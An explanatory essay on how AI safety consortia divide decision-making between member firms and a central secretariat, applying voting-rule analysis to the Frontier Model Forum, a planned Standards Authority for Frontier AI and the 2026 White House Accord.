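# Who decides in an AI safety consortium: member vetoes and the authority of a central secretariat

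## What a safety consortium is and who can decide in it

An AI safety consortium is an organisation that competing AI developers set up and fund to do safety work together. Its member firms are the companies that belong to it and follow its rules. Its secretariat is its permanent staff and their director, who work for the consortium and not for any member. Members and staff will sometimes want different things, so a consortium needs rules on which decisions a member can block and which the staff, or a board independent of the members, can take alone.

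In a hypothetical consortium, seven firms share a safety standard for frontier models, the models at or near the highest general capability of their time. One of its tests measures whether a model can break into a computer network without human help, and each model gets a single attempt. The secretariat concludes that a single attempt misses much of what a model can do, and proposes ten attempts with better tools. One member is three weeks from launching a model, and its engineers find that the model fails the new test. The firm objects that the new test is unproven and that nobody should change a standard so close to a launch. The secretariat's director replies that the launch is what makes the change urgent. Both arguments are reasonable, though the firm also has a large financial stake in its own. Whether it must wait depends on what the seven firms agreed when they founded the consortium,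 probably when none of them had a launch at risk.

### Why competitors set up joint bodies

Firms form a consortium partly to protect a reputation they share. After a serious accident with one company's model, public anger and new laws are likely to affect the others too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) placed OpenAI's announcement of the project in the context of rising fear of AI and pressure to make it safer. That is better evidence of timing than of motive, but other industries have organised for the same reason. In a letter to an unnamed trade association, the US tax authority, the IRS (2024), summarised a 1967 ruling about small-loan companies. They had formed a body that kept a file of all open loans, so that no customer could borrow too much from several lenders at once. The IRS accepted that the body served a common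 business interest because it protected all its members from public criticism.

The firms also face the same dangers. A method that defeats one developer's safeguards may well work on another's, so a warning from the first firm hit is useful to the others. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that US companies had collectively urged caution over AI's threat to cyber security, days before executives of six rival or partner companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attended the launch of joint principles at Buckingham Palace.

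Companies also fear slowing down alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has repeatedly called for slower development, but a company that holds a model back on its own risks losing customers to one that does not. A common rule removes that risk if it binds every company.

These motives favor different designs. A firm that mainly wants to protect the industry's reputation can accept a consortium that publishes good advice and binds nobody. A firm that wants to slow down without losing its customers needs a consortium that can hold back a rival, and it has to accept that the same rule may one day hold back its own product. The Buckingham Palace principles are mild. They include the statement that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", which is too general to rule out any launch. The National noted that the principles' backers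 did not design them to shape future regulation.

Another reason for developers to do this work themselves is that they know the most about it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that frontier developers are best placed to devise new safety practices, that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. These are assumptions behind the paper's advice to regulators, not findings. If they hold, a consortium has a problem because the people best able to judge a test work for the companies that stand to lose by it.

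### Standards, evaluation and incident handling

A consortium can do three kinds of work. It can write standards for what members must do before and after they release a model. It can evaluate models against those standards, especially through pre-release evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before users get it. It can also handle incidents by collecting reports of what went wrong, warning other members and perhaps recommending that a firm restrict or withdraw a system. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the three companies plan to launch by early 2027, would write standards for testing, incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors.

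A safety consortium has more time for some decisions than for others. Members can argue over a standard for months. An evaluation has to finish before a launch date, and it concerns one firm's product, whose details the firm will not want its competitors to see. An incident may leave only hours to respond. A voting procedure that works tolerably for standards can therefore be useless for an incident.

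The division of power between these functions also depends on how precisely the members write the standard, so a designer can't tell who decides from the vote on the standard alone. Schuett and colleagues contrast a principle, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, with a rule that prescribes a particular testing protocol. If the seven firms adopt only the principle and leave the secretariat to apply it, the staff decide in practice what passes. If the firms write the protocol themselves, down to the number of attempts, they make that decision and the staff only run the test.

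### The parties

Members seldom all have the same rights. Mplify, an industry body for network services, has seven classes of member, only some of which can vote. A consortium that gives every member a vote also needs a rule on ownership, or a firm could enrol a subsidiary and vote twice. The bylaws of the Ultra HD Forum (2022), a television-technology consortium, define control of another company as holding more than 50 per cent of the votes that elect its directors. The board can exempt an organisation from the resulting "affiliate" status only by a supermajority, a required share of votes above one half and below unanimity. A 50 per cent threshold does not cover a large minority shareholder, which matters in AI because some of the biggest developers have invested in their rivals.

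A board usually oversees the secretariat. An operating board is made up of employees of member firms, as at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for frontier AI safety founded in 2023. Someone on such a board may vote on a test while also being responsible for a product launch. Some or all of the seats can also go to independent directors, who have no employment or financial tie to a member firm. The secretariat's director may or may not have a vote. For example, the bylaws of the Open Music Initiative (2019), a Massachusetts non-profit, keep its executive director off the board.

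Outside auditors inspect a firm and report whether its practice matches the standard, but someone else may decide what follows from their report. In the safety association that the IRS described in its 2024 letter, auditors visit a facility in at least two stages, interview staff, read internal audit reports and write a final report. A review committee of the association then decides whether to certify. Anyone judging a consortium should therefore find out who acts on the auditors' findings.

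Government may have no role, or it may act as a backstop, a public authority that can approve, overrule or enforce the private body's decisions. It can also endorse a voluntary commitment. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes one such commitment, from the White House and several leading AI companies, as a path toward a self-regulation standard.

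### What the usual legal form allows

The usual legal form in the United States is the trade association under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code. The IRS calls it a business league and defines it as an association of persons with a common business interest that is not run for profit and passes none of its net earnings to any private shareholder or individual. Its activities must improve conditions in a whole line of business. The IRS's *Examples of common business interests* includes promoting higher business standards. A league may lobby to serve its purpose, though the Frontier Model Forum states that it does not. Under the IRS's *Exemption requirements*, a league must also receive meaningful support from its members, so a consortium that wanted its secretariat to take no money from members would need another legal form.

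Testing can make this form difficult to use. The IRS's *Business activities under Code Section 501(c)(6)* lists activities that do not qualify for exemption, including testing the safety of electrical products for commercial enterprises, and providing laboratory services when these are an organisation's principal activity and only source of income. The IRS's *Business league* adds that an organisation engaged primarily in performing particular services for its members or others is not exempt. A consortium whose main business was testing members' models for a fee would come close to fitting both descriptions.

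Yet the IRS has accepted testing and certification when they serve an industry as a whole. In a 1970 ruling, which its 2024 letter summarised, manufacturers had set up a programme to test a product and award a seal. Any manufacturer could apply, member or not, about 90 per cent of the industry took part, and fees only covered costs. The IRS treated this as self-regulation. In another 1970 ruling, it refused exemption to an association that mainly advertised a quality trademark. Only members could use the mark, even where a non-member's product might have met the same standard, and the advertising aimed to give members an advantage over other manufacturers.

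The association in the 2024 letter had not crossed that line. According to a summary of the decision, *Private Letter Ruling 202415003*, it certified members and non-members on identical terms and sold no consulting to the firms it audited, and the tax authority left the certification income in question untaxed. Such a letter applies only to the association that requested it, but an AI consortium that plans to test models would still be prudent to open its tests and any seal to non-members. Membership may matter too, since IRS examiners check that a league's actual membership is not just one segment of a line of business, and frontier developers are a handful of companies in a much larger industry.

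These conditions do not determine who votes on what, and they allow a consortium to do more than advise its members. The small-loan companies in the 1967 ruling had agreed to clear every applicant's name with their joint body and could not make loans against the state banking department's recommendations. The founders decide in the bylaws how much a consortium can demand of its members and who in it makes the demand.

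### Vetoes, reserved matters and delegated authority

A formal veto is a member's right, written into the rules, to stop a decision alone. If the seven firms' bylaws require every member to consent to a new test, the launching firm can veto the test by voting no.

A practical veto is the power to stop a decision without a formal right to do so, by leaving, withholding money or withholding access. The launching firm has this power regardless of the bylaws, because its model runs on computers it controls. The secretariat cannot make even one of its ten attempts unless the firm gives it access. Rules can make a practical veto harder to use. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, asks member firms on its *Membership* page to commit to at least three years of financial support. This makes a sudden withdrawal of money harder to justify, but it does not stop a firm from withholding access.

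A reserved matter is a decision that the rules keep for the members and deny to the secretariat. Delegated authority is the secretariat's power to make a defined class of decisions without asking the members each time. Most disputes are likely to be about which category a decision falls into. Suppose the bylaws reserve "adoption of standards" to the members and delegate "technical maintenance of tests" to the staff. If a test changes from one attempt to ten, the director will call the change maintenance, and the launching firm will call it a new standard. Both readings are plausible, so whoever has the authority to classify the change controls the decision, and the bylaws can't settle the dispute unless they specify who that is.

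### A scale from unanimity to the director alone

There are several arrangements between a members' veto and a strong secretariat, though people tend to discuss the choice as one between those two. The table below applies six arrangements to the seven-firm case, assuming each member has one vote and uses it.

| Arrangement | What it takes to adopt the stricter test | What the launching firm needs to stop it |
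|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All seven members | Its own vote |
| Two-thirds supermajority | Five members | Two allies |
| Simple majority | Four members | Three allies |
| Independent board | A majority of directors with no tie to a member | An argument that persuades those directors |
| Director, subject to later reversal | The director's decision, which applies at once | Enough votes to reverse it afterwards |
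| Director alone | The director's decision | No formal means |

How much authority a director has when members can reverse decisions later depends on the voting rules. If the director's decision stands unless five members vote to overturn it, the launching firm has to find four allies, and the director is close to acting alone. If the decision lapses after thirty days unless four members confirm it, the arrangement is little more than a simple majority vote, except that the decision takes effect before the members vote. An independent board's power to act can vary just as much, because its rules might require its directors to be unanimous.

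A consortium can use different decision rules for different matters. Its members could require unanimity to change the mission but let the director issue incident warnings alone. Schuett and colleagues make a similar point about regulation, where they expect the right degree of detail to vary between requirements and over time.

### Five questions to ask of any such body

1. Who proposes? If only members can put a test on the agenda, the secretariat's ten attempts may never reach a vote, and the voting rule makes no difference.

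2. Who approves? Bylaws usually give some answer to this. It is worth checking whether a firm with a launch at stake votes on its own case, and whether approval of a general standard also covers the later decisions that apply it.

3. Who can delay? A firm three weeks from launch does not have to defeat the new test. A sixty-day consultation period will do, and any member able to demand one has something very like a veto. Delay can also favour the staff, if the rules oblige a firm to hold its launch until a review is finished.

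4. Who can overturn? This may be the operating board, an appeal panel or a government agency. What applies in the meantime matters as much as who hears the appeal, since a test that stays suspended for the length of an appeal will not catch the model that caused the quarrel.

5. What happens to a member that refuses? The consequence might be publication of the refusal, loss of a certificate, expulsion or nothing. Founders can get a long way into planning without an answer: when Stan reported on the proposed Standards Authority in September 2026, nobody had yet set out its enforcement powers. If the seven firms have no answer either, the launching firm can lose the vote and still release its model on schedule.

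## Who has the final say in current and planned AI bodies

In December 2026 the leading American developers had two joint arrangements in place and a third in preparation. The Frontier Model Forum has existed since 2023. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026; it is a set of voluntary promises and has no central staff. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the third, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As far as public accounts show, each developer still decides for itself whether to release a model.

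The table below applies the five questions to each arrangement. "Not stated" means that the answer appears in neither the organisation's own description nor the press reports discussed in this section. It is not evidence for or against a member veto.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority (planned) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (mid-2025) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders; membership rules undecided | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
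| Who proposes? | Not stated; an executive director leads the Forum | Not stated; a working group is drawing up the plan | Each company, for its own controls |
| Who approves? | Not stated; a board of members' representatives oversees the Forum | Not stated | Each company, for its own controls; not stated for shared standards |
| Who can delay? | Not stated; each member must have a process that can delay its own models | Not stated | Each company, because the deadlines do not bind |
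| Who can overturn? | Not stated | Not stated; the current plan has no government overseer | A committee of each company's own board |
| What happens to a member that refuses? | Not stated | Undecided in September 2026 | No legal penalty |

### The Frontier Model Forum

None of the Frontier Model Forum's three mandates gives it authority over a member's product. The Forum lists them as identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards, advancing the science of frontier AI safety and security, and helping government, academia, civil society and industry share information. It focuses on large risks to public safety, such as chemical, biological and nuclear threats and advanced cyber attacks. In the seven-firm case, a body like this could publish a paper recommending ten attempts instead of one. The launching firm would not need a veto, because it could ignore the recommendation.

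Chris Meserole, the executive director, leads the Forum under its operating board. The Forum does not state, in its governance summary or on its membership page, how the board votes or which decisions it leaves to Meserole. Whether each company represented on the board has a veto depends on the voting rule. If six firms have one vote each, a single firm can block a decision under unanimity, but three must oppose it under a simple or two-thirds majority, since both require four votes. The board may also have delegated most of the work to the director and vote on little besides the budget.

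Outsiders can quickly learn from published bylaws who has the final say. For example, the Ultra HD Forum's board decides affiliate status by supermajority, so it doesn't need unanimity. Anyone assessing the Frontier Model Forum should ask for the equivalent rule on each of its reserved matters, especially the admission of members.

The Frontier Model Forum's admission criteria leave room for judgement. Applicants must show that they have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, that they have a record on safety, and that they intend to contribute. For membership purposes, the Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, on a range of ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The pool of eligible firms therefore changes as the field advances, and somebody has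 to pick the benchmarks and judge borderline cases. If existing members do this, they are deciding whether to admit a competitor. The Forum deliberately made its definition broader than the current state of the art, which would make it harder to justify excluding a close rival.

The Forum's safety criterion is strict for an advisory body. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and support outside research, including third-party evaluations. It must also have a review process that may lead it to delay or suspend a deployment, but the member makes that decision. A company whose process had never delayed a deployment could still satisfy the wording, and the Forum's mandates do not include ordering a delay.

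In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board, with members from a range of backgrounds, to help guide its strategy and priorities. It also promised a charter and an executive board, and planned to consult civil society and governments. Its current governance summary mentions only the executive director and the operating board, but the summary is a few sentences long, so the omission is weak evidence about what became of the advisory board. The advisory board would probably not have had the final say anyway, because advisers can embarrass directors by disagreeing with them in public but can't outvote them.

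### Rival proposals for a stronger body

The Standards Authority was a more ambitious idea than the Forum. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI efforts, proposed an American body to test leading models before their public launch. The Straits Times reported that he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry, in this case under a government agency. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need excellent technical staff and a great deal of computing power.

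Of everything in this proposal, testing would help a secretariat most, because staff who test models themselves don't have to rely on a member's account of its product. In the seven-firm case, staff could show the board what ten attempts had revealed, so the argument about whether the new test was "unproven" would at least be based on results.

Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August but remains chair of Google DeepMind. The National reported that he intends to spend more time on policy, so he may help shape the new body. He could not serve on its board as an independent director while he chairs Google DeepMind.

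Dario Amodei proposed a different arrangement in September. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest of the month, he wanted outside evaluators to have permanent access to developers so that they could verify safety measures. He also wanted the leading developers to coordinate on common safety standards, for which he requested a narrow antitrust waiver, and democratic and authoritarian governments to coordinate with each other. Permanent access would weaken one practical veto, because a firm could no longer block a test just by failing to arrange access. It could still expel the evaluators, but that would be much more conspicuous. Someone else would still need the authority to delay a launch if the evaluators found a problem, since access alone would not let them do so.

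Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call and, as Fladgate also reported, suggested that competing developers test one another's models before release. This would need hardly any central staff, but it would give each firm an early look at its rivals' products and a commercial reason to find fault with them. Two firms due to test each other might instead agree to go easy on each other. Either way, the firms would need a neutral party to settle disputes about the results, so they would still need much of a central secretariat.

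Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, saw less need for a joint body because, he argued, developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. If he is right, such a body can add little beyond advice. His argument is weakest when a firm keeps all the profit from an early launch but shares the damage from an accident with everyone else.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted their joint body to have federal oversight, as Stan reported. The White House considered a public-private regulator for AI and drafted an executive order, according to 李 (2026) in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The article attributes the plan's failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, while Stan attributes it to a lack of support inside the administration. Both explanations may be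 correct, since objections from such prominent executives could easily have turned officials against the order.

The White House told the three companies that they had to find consensus in the industry before the government would get involved. This condition gave large companies outside the group a practical veto, because they could prevent federal backing by continuing to object. The strength of this veto depends on what the White House would accept as consensus. One objector may not matter much if most big developers agreeing is enough, but if all of them must agree, Meta alone could keep the new body without a government backstop for as long as it liked.

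Governments abroad could also provide a backstop. According to Stan, 21 countries and the European Union called on 22 September 2026 for international oversight of frontier AI. The National reported that the British government wants to use its G20 presidency to assemble a regulatory "coalition of the willing". These are statements of intent, and only an agency with legal powers could overrule a private standards body.

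### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch a standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The companies had been discussing the idea before Amodei published his essay on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. No reliable report of a launch seems to have appeared by 4 December.

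OpenAI has confirmed publicly that it is working with Anthropic and Google on such a body. The body's name, functions and candidates for leadership are less certain, because they come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Other outlets have mostly repeated that report, so the coverage amounts to roughly one source. Stan noted that The Next Web had not verified the report.

According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the Authority would write standards for testing, incident reports and auditors. It would also support outside organisations that test models before deployment, and would define how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice.

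Defining the voluntary commitments could be the greatest of these powers. Developers have written their promises in their own words, and each largely judges for itself whether it has kept them. Suppose the launching firm has promised to test "thoroughly" whether its models can break into networks. If the Authority's staff can rule that a thorough test means ten attempts, they can set a standard without a member vote. To prevent this, the founders would have to make interpretation a reserved matter, but then each firm would help decide what its own promises mean.

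Setting auditors' qualifications is a similar but less visible power. Staff who can turn away a lenient auditor influence every later audit, even if they never see a model themselves. A consortium's designer should look at who writes the qualifications and who can withdraw them from an auditor whose findings a member dislikes.

The working group has not agreed on whether the Authority should run its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests models. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want the Authority to add evaluations, but nobody has settled how the two would divide the work. The outcome will affect both the quality of the testing and the position of the secretariat, which without its own tests would depend on evidence from CAISI, outside evaluators and the firms themselves.

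Which developers the standards would cover is also unsettled. According to 李, the Authority would set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation. The first round would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Whoever sets the threshold would therefore have considerable power over competitors. A low threshold would impose testing costs on smaller rivals, and a high one might exempt a founder's cheaper models from evaluation. The founders have an interest in both results, which is a good reason to have people who don't work for them set the threshold.

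It is also unclear how the Authority would apply its standards to a company that had not joined. A private body can bind its members by contract, but without a government backstop it has no obvious way to make Meta comply, however capable Meta's models become, unless Meta joins or its customers insist on compliance. The Authority could therefore announce that a model had crossed the threshold but be unable to make its developer submit to a test.

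For chief executive, the working group reportedly considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Its shortlist for chair included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the venture capitalist David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI research non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Some people on the list had not yet been formally approached, and some may reportedly no longer be under consideration.

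A famous chief executive could resign in public protest, which would give them some power whatever the bylaws contain. But before anyone could call the leadership independent, the founders would need to settle more ordinary matters, most importantly who can dismiss the chief executive. If the three companies can do so by a simple vote, a chief executive with wide delegated authority will probably still check with them before using it. Christiano's seat on the OpenAI foundation's board might not disqualify him as an adviser, but the founders would also have to decide whether it was compatible with a vote on OpenAI's models.

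Neither 李 nor Asianet Newsable reports a voting rule. The choice would matter more than usual in a body with three founders. If each had one representative on the board, any two could outvote the third under a simple majority, while unanimity would give each a veto. A two-thirds requirement would have the same effect as a simple majority. Founders who wanted something between majority rule and unanimity would have to add members or independent directors.

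Adding members would partly answer the objection of Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but The Straits Times quoted him as saying the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the ...". Gomez runs a competitor and has an interest in the answer, but his concern is valid because a standard that three firms write will suit the way those firms build and sell models. Some people in the industry also worry that developers of open-source models might have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

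Under unanimity, however, every firm that joins brings another veto, so a body that admits all its critics may become unable to adopt anything that one of them dislikes. A majority rule avoids this but makes joining riskier for a firm that expects to be in the minority. Independent directors might be a better answer to Gomez than more company seats, because they can represent developers outside the founding group without giving each of them a veto. That works only if the founders don't choose all the independent directors themselves.

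Other critics doubt the whole approach. Bill Gates has argued that self-regulation is not enough for AI, as Stan reported. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that such bodies don't necessarily solve problems of AI governance, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public concern. The remark comes from one unnamed person, but the overlap in membership gives it some weight, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Forum. If they want the Authority to be more than a second Forum, they will have to let it make a decision that the Forum cannot, and so far nobody has reported that it will be able to make any decision a founder could not ignore.

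### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is based on the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely.

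The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promises to have:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack into technical systems.
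2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The final say therefore rests with the company's board. An external auditor can report that the controls have failed, but a committee of the company's directors decides what to do next. "Independent" has a narrower meaning here than it does for a consortium. A director can be independent of the company's management and still have a duty to the company, including an interest in its profits. That duty would disqualify the director from an independent seat on a consortium's board. The committee may restrain a reckless chief executive, but it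 is a much weaker check on a board that agrees with him.

The agreement also allows firms to check different things. It creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. In the seven-firm case, the launching firm could keep its single attempt and hire an auditor to confirm that it ran the test correctly, while a competitor could make ten attempts. Both could claim to have followed the accord, and neither could formally challenge the other.

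The companies' promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices is the only part of the accord that resembles a consortium. Its quoted text contains no rule for reaching agreement and provides no staff to prepare proposals. If the meetings produce a common standard, each company will still apply it through its own controls and auditor. The meetings could become more important if the Standards Authority supplied the drafts, but Meta and Nvidia would then have to accept drafts from a body that their competitors and customers founded.

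Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a public-private regulator, but Meta and Nvidia both signed on to an arrangement in which each firm controls its own safety decisions, and Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step". One case can't prove much, and a public invitation from the president is hard to refuse. Still, it fits a pattern that a designer should expect. Companies join more readily when they don't have to give up any decisions, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of a body's authority.

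The government's role has grown somewhat since September. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to advise on how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on risks in three areas, one of which is the control of models and accountability for them. On 3 December, members of the task force met the companies and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, still described the accord as nonbinding.

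CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

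These deadlines make failure easier to see, because a journalist can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. Before December there was no date to check against. The deadlines don't change who decides, because each company still chooses the auditor and applies the controls, and CNA reports no penalty for being late. The order is also a little awkward, since the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, and a committee that meets on the last permitted day may be reviewing controls that took effect that week. None of the reported dates is a deadline for completing an audit.

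The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Codifying them could add the government backstop that the accord lacks. But the task force's 120 days end around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the January deadline, so it will have to advise before anyone can know much about how well the companies' controls work.

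## How voting rules and delegation change the outcome

Giving every member a veto can block proposals that almost all members support. Suppose a consortium has six members, and each accepts a given proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Under unanimity, the chance that the proposal passes is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. If five votes are enough, the proposal can pass despite one refusal, and the chance rises to 89 per cent. If four votes are enough, it rises to 98 per cent.

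The gap grows with the number of decisions. If a standard has ten clauses and the members vote on each separately, all ten pass 85 per cent of the time when four votes are enough, but less than 0.2 per cent of the time under unanimity. The gap also grows with membership. With twelve members instead of six, the chance that any one vote is unanimous falls from 53 to 28 per cent.

In practice, AI developers' votes are correlated because the firms sell similar products and face similar costs. If all six always voted alike, the proposal would pass 90 per cent of the time under every voting rule. Firms also trade votes, and a proposer who knows that one firm can block a proposal will usually rewrite it to suit that firm. A consortium with vetoes may therefore reject few proposals and still end up with weak standards.

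### Strictness and coverage

A hypothetical consortium measures strictness on a scale where 1 means no standard and higher numbers mean more demanding tests. Its six member firms prefer levels 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Each accepts any level at least as close to its preference as 1 is. The firm that prefers 2 therefore accepts anything up to 3, the firm that prefers 3 anything up to 5, and the firm that prefers 5 anything up to 9. The other three accept even higher levels. The secretariat wants 7 and makes the members one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

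| Votes required | Level the secretariat gets | Firms that would rather have no standard | Members left if those firms leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 3 | None | Six |
| Five | 5 | The firm that prefers 2 | Five |
| Four | 7 | The firms that prefer 2 and 3 | Four |

Under unanimity, the most reluctant firm keeps the limit at 3, although four of the six firms prefer 5 to 3. A lower voting threshold lets the others outvote that firm, but membership is voluntary, so they can't make it stay. At level 5 one firm does better by leaving, and at level 7 two do. The members therefore have to choose between a strict rule and wide coverage.

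Which voting rule is safer depends on how the harm comes about. If each developer adds a separate risk, the average level matters most. Counting firms that leave as level 1, the average is 3 under unanimity, 4.3 with five votes and 5 with four, so the four-vote rule does better even after losing two members. But if attackers can pick the model with the weakest safeguards, the lowest level matters most, and six firms at 3 are safer than four at 7 and two at 1. Departures may also spread, because a firm that would accept level 7 when all its rivals do may refuse once two of them are selling untested models.

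The conflict between strictness and coverage arises partly because every member has to meet the same level. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, modelled treaties that let each country have its own level, and the conflict disappeared. In the six-firm case, the secretariat could ask for 3 from the most reluctant firm, 5 from the next and 7 from the other four. All six would stay, and the average would rise to 6. Gilligan's examples include the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which let countries keep different levels of emissions. When it came into force, its members accounted for 82 per cent of the world's chlorofluorocarbon consumption.

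This solution suits AI less well. A cut in emissions helps the ozone layer whichever country makes it, but one firm's careful testing does not make a rival's model safer. The stricter firms would also resent a rule that let a competitor launch sooner. A consortium could instead adopt one rule that requires more of firms with more capable models. That works if the reluctant firms have the weaker models, but not if the firm with the most capable model is reluctant.

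Evidence from trade suggests that the conflict is hard to avoid. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* estimated how much the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization, increased trade among their members. The effect of each was largest when it had the fewest members, and eventually became statistically insignificant as more countries joined. Later members may have differed from the founders in other ways, so this does not prove that adding members weakened the two bodies.

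### Why a firm might give up its veto

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic account of how a rational person would choose a voting rule in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. Requiring more people to agree reduces the harm a person can expect from decisions that others take against their interests, and unanimity reduces it to zero. But it also increases the time and effort needed to reach agreement. The best rule minimizes the sum of this harm and effort, so it will usually differ from one kind of decision to another.

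Agreement becomes harder to reach as a rule requires more votes, and the difficulty rises especially fast near unanimity. When four of six votes are enough, the other firms can ignore one that demands too much, because another firm's vote will do. When all six are necessary, no firm can be replaced, so one that likes a proposal may still oppose it to win a concession on something else. For this reason, the 0.9 in the first example would probably be lower under unanimity, and the result would fall below 53 per cent.

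A numerical example in Maggi and Morelli (2003), *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, shows why members might agree in advance to be outvoted. If two members both take some action, one ends up 0.5 better off and the other 0.2 worse off. A unanimity rule blocks the action, even though the two would gain 0.3 in total. If each expects to be on the losing side about as often as the other, both gain in the long run from a rule that makes them act.

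However, a member that loses the vote still saves 0.2 by refusing to comply. Maggi and Morelli study organisations that, like a safety consortium without government backing, cannot force their members to comply. A member complies with a decision it opposed only if it values future cooperation more than what it would save by refusing. In their model, some form of majority rule is usually best when members care enough about the future, expect to remain members and take joint decisions often. When these conditions are too weak, the best rule they can sustain is unanimity. In intermediate cases, an organisation may do best with unanimity for high-stakes decisions and majority rule for the rest.

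An AI developer that thinks its next two models will decide whether it survives has little reason to accept losing a vote. The theoretical model also assumes that members don't know which side of future disputes they will be on, but AI firms can often guess. For example, a company with more computing power than its rivals can foresee that expensive tests will hurt those rivals more. Founders will therefore find it harder to agree on majority rule than the theoretical model suggests.

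In Maggi and Morelli's model, similar interests among members favour majority rule over unanimity. A plausible reason is that members who usually agree rarely lose a vote, so they have more to gain from keeping the arrangement going.

### Who controls the proposal

The secretariat did well in the six-firm case because the members could only accept or reject its offer. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses this advantage in public budgeting. An official who wants to spend a lot proposes a sum, and voters can either approve it or accept the default set by law. They may approve far more than most of them want because the default would be worse.

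If a standard needs four votes to pass, the six firms could end up with very different standards depending on who may propose and amend. The secretariat gets a standard of 7 if nobody can amend its proposal. If four votes are also enough to amend it, the firms that prefer 2, 3, 5 and 6 will lower it to 6. If only the firm that prefers 2 may propose, it will propose 2, and all six will accept because each prefers 2 to no standard.

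The number of votes needed to amend a proposal therefore matters. *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam* (Pollack, 1999) describes a procedure in which European Union governments could adopt a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, by supermajority but could amend it only unanimously. This gave the Commission considerable power over the result. In the six-firm case, the same rule would let the firms that prefer 7 and 8 block the cut to 6. Where governments needed unanimity even to adopt a proposal, the Commission's right to propose gave it little or no power.

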